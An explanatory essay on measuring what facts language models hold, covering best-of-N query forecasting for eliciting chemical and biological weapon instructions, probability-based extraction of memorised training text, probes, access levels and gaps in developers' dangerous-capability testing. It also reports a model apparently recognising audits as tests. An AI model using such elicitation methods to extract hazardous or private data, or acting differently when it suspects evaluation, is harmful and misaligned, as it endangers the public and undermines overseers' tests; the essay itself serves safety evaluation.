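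1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

A few unusually effective queries can account for most of this risk, and a small test may not include any of them. Jones and colleagues therefore predict how effective the best query in a larger set would be. They assume that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the best query's success rate. If the best of 100 queries has a success rate of 0.01 percent and the best of 1,000 has 0.1 percent, −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, so the factor is 0.75. Applying that factor again gives about 0.6 percent for the best of 10,000 queries and 2 percent for the best of 100,000.

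One study tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. It used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest success rate among 10,000 to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. No one seems to have tried the method on ordinary facts, but the same reasoning applies, since asking a question a thousand times in one wording reveals little about how well the best of a thousand wordings would work.

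### Computing the probability directly

If an interface returns token probabilities, a tester can calculate the chance of a rare answer by supplying the answer and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This takes a single run of the model. Estimating a chance of 0.03 percent by sampling, with a standard error of a tenth of that value, would take more than 300,000 samples.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, used this calculation to study how readily models reproduce their training text. They gave a model the start of a passage and computed the probability that it would continue exactly as in the original. For 250 passages from Wikipedia, the results matched those from sampling 1,000 continuations of each.

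A single greedy answer, built by choosing the most probable token at each step, can fail to reveal text a model has memorized. Pythia 12B, an open model, had a 16.2 percent chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens of one passage when sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so it would take about six attempts on average. Greedy decoding never produced those 50 tokens because the correct 37th token was only the second most probable. Hayes and colleagues point out that developers' reports on Gemini and Llama models relied on the greedy test and so may have understated how much training text users can extract. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a set of tools for privacy audits, includes the probability-based version of the test.

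The calculation covers one exact wording, so the chance that the model states the fact in any form is at least as high as the result. Jones and colleagues used it for most of their experiments because it takes little compute, but they caution that it may not reflect how often the model gives useful instructions.

Thinking makes the calculation harder. When a model writes a text *t* before its answer, the probability of the answer *a* to a question *q* is an average over everything it might have written first:

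P(a | q) = Σ P(t | q) × P(a | q, t)

The sum has too many terms to compute in full, so a tester has to sample some lines of thought and calculate the answer's probability after each one. This still takes far fewer runs than waiting for a rare answer to appear, unless only a rare line of thought leads to it.

A model may hold a fact even when it gives the correct answer a very low probability. Gekhman and colleagues found correct answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples, even though a probe ranked them above every wrong candidate.

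### Eight tests and the access they need

The tests in this table can each detect facts that the ones above it miss, though a fact that passes one test does not always pass those below it:

| Test | What it adds | Access needed | Right answer needed to run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | What a user typically gets | Ordinary interface | No |
| Many samples | Answers the model rarely gives | Ordinary interface | No |
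| Thinking | Facts that come back after intermediate text | Ordinary interface with a thinking mode | No |
| Original context | Facts the model gives only in a familiar passage | Ordinary interface | The passage that states it |
| Recognition | Answers the model can pick but not produce | Ordinary interface | Yes |
| Output scores | The chance of a rare answer, and a ranking of candidates | Token probabilities | Yes |
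| Probes | Information in the hidden states that common output scores miss | Hidden states | Yes |
| Further training | Facts in the weights that other tests no longer detect | A fine-tuning service or the weights | No, if training uses other facts |

For the tests marked "no", a tester still has to check the answers, but can do so after the model has given them.

The first five tests work through a commercial interface. A rough version of P(True) does too, because a tester can ask the model to judge the same answer 100 times and count how often it accepts it. This estimates the probability to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a firm verdict from an uncertain one, but often not enough to rank candidate answers with similar probabilities.

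In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort evaluators' access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can only send queries and read the outputs, which sometimes include the model's thinking. Grey-box access can add token probabilities, some hidden states and fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data. White-box access gives them all hidden states and lets them train the model with any objective they choose.

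Probing does not always require a copy of the weights, since a developer could compute the hidden states on its own servers and send them to an evaluator. Some companies also let customers pay to fine-tune models whose weights stay private. But developers have reasons to be careful with even limited access. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use token probabilities to work out details of a model's design, such as the size of its hidden states.

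### Checking a list and finding something new

Scoring, recognition and probing can test only for facts that someone has already written down. A person who worries that a model has memorised their phone number can supply the number and compute its probability under the model. Someone who wants to find out which phone numbers the model has memorised, without a list to start from, has to let the model write numbers and then check them.

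The same limit applies to hazardous knowledge. Experts can list dangerous facts and test a model on each one, but they may not think of a useful detail it learned from an obscure paper. Only tests in which the model writes its own answers could reveal that detail. A trained probe can help choose among those answers without being given the right one, as it did for Orgad and colleagues, but it can't choose an answer the model never writes.

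Developers can search their own training data, so they could take every phone number in it and compute how likely the model is to complete each one. Outside researchers can do this only with models whose training data is public.

### How evaluators look for hazardous knowledge

Evaluators call it under-elicitation when a test fails to bring out what a model can do. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose models, asks developers to minimise it. The code suggests methods such as giving the model more computation or tools, improving the prompts and fine-tuning. It also asks for evaluators to have access to hidden states and raw output scores "as appropriate". The code is voluntary because developers may show in other ways that they comply with the law, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*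 (2025) explains.

The UK government's AI Security Institute calls it a key priority to avoid underestimating what models can do. Its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists methods for drawing out a model's abilities: better prompts, tools, choosing the best of several responses, and having copies of a model criticise one another. The paper cites research in which such methods improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times more training computation would. None of the listed methods requires access to a model's internals.

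Published tests of recent models also judge their output. The system card Anthropic released with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 describes tests for chemical and biological risks, all of which judged what the model, or people working with it, produced. They included sessions in which experts and non-experts probed the model, a planning exercise for biologists, long virology tasks, multiple-choice questions and the design of genetic sequences. Refusals had lowered the scores on several tests, so the testers used an earlier version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, though it still occasionally refused.

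Some testers in Anthropic's study said they needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful information. A poor answer can therefore be due as much to the question as to the model.

Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make known chemical or biological weapons, so it treated the model as if it would and applied the matching safeguards. This is sensible, because failing to find a capability does not prove that the model lacks it. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of a higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons. It based this partly on the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement. Experts could observe these directly, so the conclusion depends less on whether the model holds a particular fact.

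*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, covers versions of OpenAI's model with and without safeguards. OpenAI advised the testers on how to get the best performance. One version scored about 61 percent on a virology test on which experts average about 22 percent. SecureBio ran the test at least ten times and left refused questions out of the scores instead of counting them as wrong. Leaving them out is reasonable because a refusal shows little about what the model knows, but the result could be misleading if the model mainly refuses the hardest questions.

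Ten runs can still miss a rare answer, and some tests use fewer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' practices, mentions results based on five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If all five attempts at a question fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 45 percent. Averaging over many questions gives a much more precise estimate of overall ability, but it can't show that the model lacks any particular piece of information.

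Developers do examine models' internals for other purposes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post about Claude Mythos 5.2, describes how Anthropic used readings of the model's internal states to check whether it treated a situation as a test and acted on that. The readings showed signs of this in 43 percent of the audit transcripts. The same kind of access would allow probes for hazardous facts, but the tests for biological and chemical risks in the Mythos 5.1 system card include none.

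Outside evaluators also work with limited time. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. SecureBio delivered its final report 14 business days after first receiving the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses AI models, had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from Anthropic. METR reported that it could not establish an upper limit on the abilities of the earlier Mythos 5 from its own tests, which covered software and AI research.

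*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. It calls for efficient ways to detect rare or suppressed abilities that are hard to bring out in a laboratory. For facts, one such method would be to compute the probability the model assigns to known dangerous answers, provided that evaluators have access to the token probabilities and keep the list of answers secure.

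### Knowledge that no realistic use brings out

Some would object that evaluators don't need to find every fact in a model, because a dangerous fact does little harm if no realistic user can get it out. A person who gets the right answer once in 3,000 attempts also gets thousands of wrong ones, and may have no way to tell which is right. A tester who detects the fact with a probe had to know it already, so the probe wouldn't help someone who wants to learn it.

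Official guidance partly reflects this view. The EU code requires developers to match the skills of realistic misusers and the ways customers will use the model. The AI Security Institute likewise considers what different attackers could achieve with their expertise and computing resources. Hayes and colleagues suggest basing the acceptable risk on how many queries an attacker can make, and enforcing that number with usage limits. If an answer has a 0.03 percent chance of appearing on each query, an attacker needs about 10,000 queries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A limit of 100 queries reduces that chance to 3 percent.

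This argument is strongest for information that is hard to verify. It is weaker for phone or credit card numbers, because an attacker can test each candidate. Usage limits apply per account, so they protect less against people who use many accounts or work together.

What counts as realistic use can also change. GPT-5 can recover most of the encoded facts it can't recall directly when thinking is switched on, which takes no special skill. If a developer releases the weights, usage limits no longer apply and anyone with enough computing power can retrain the model. Tests of ordinary use are therefore a reasonable guide to the risk from a model that stays behind an interface with strict limits, but a poor basis for deciding whether to release its weights or for concluding that unlearning has removed a fact.
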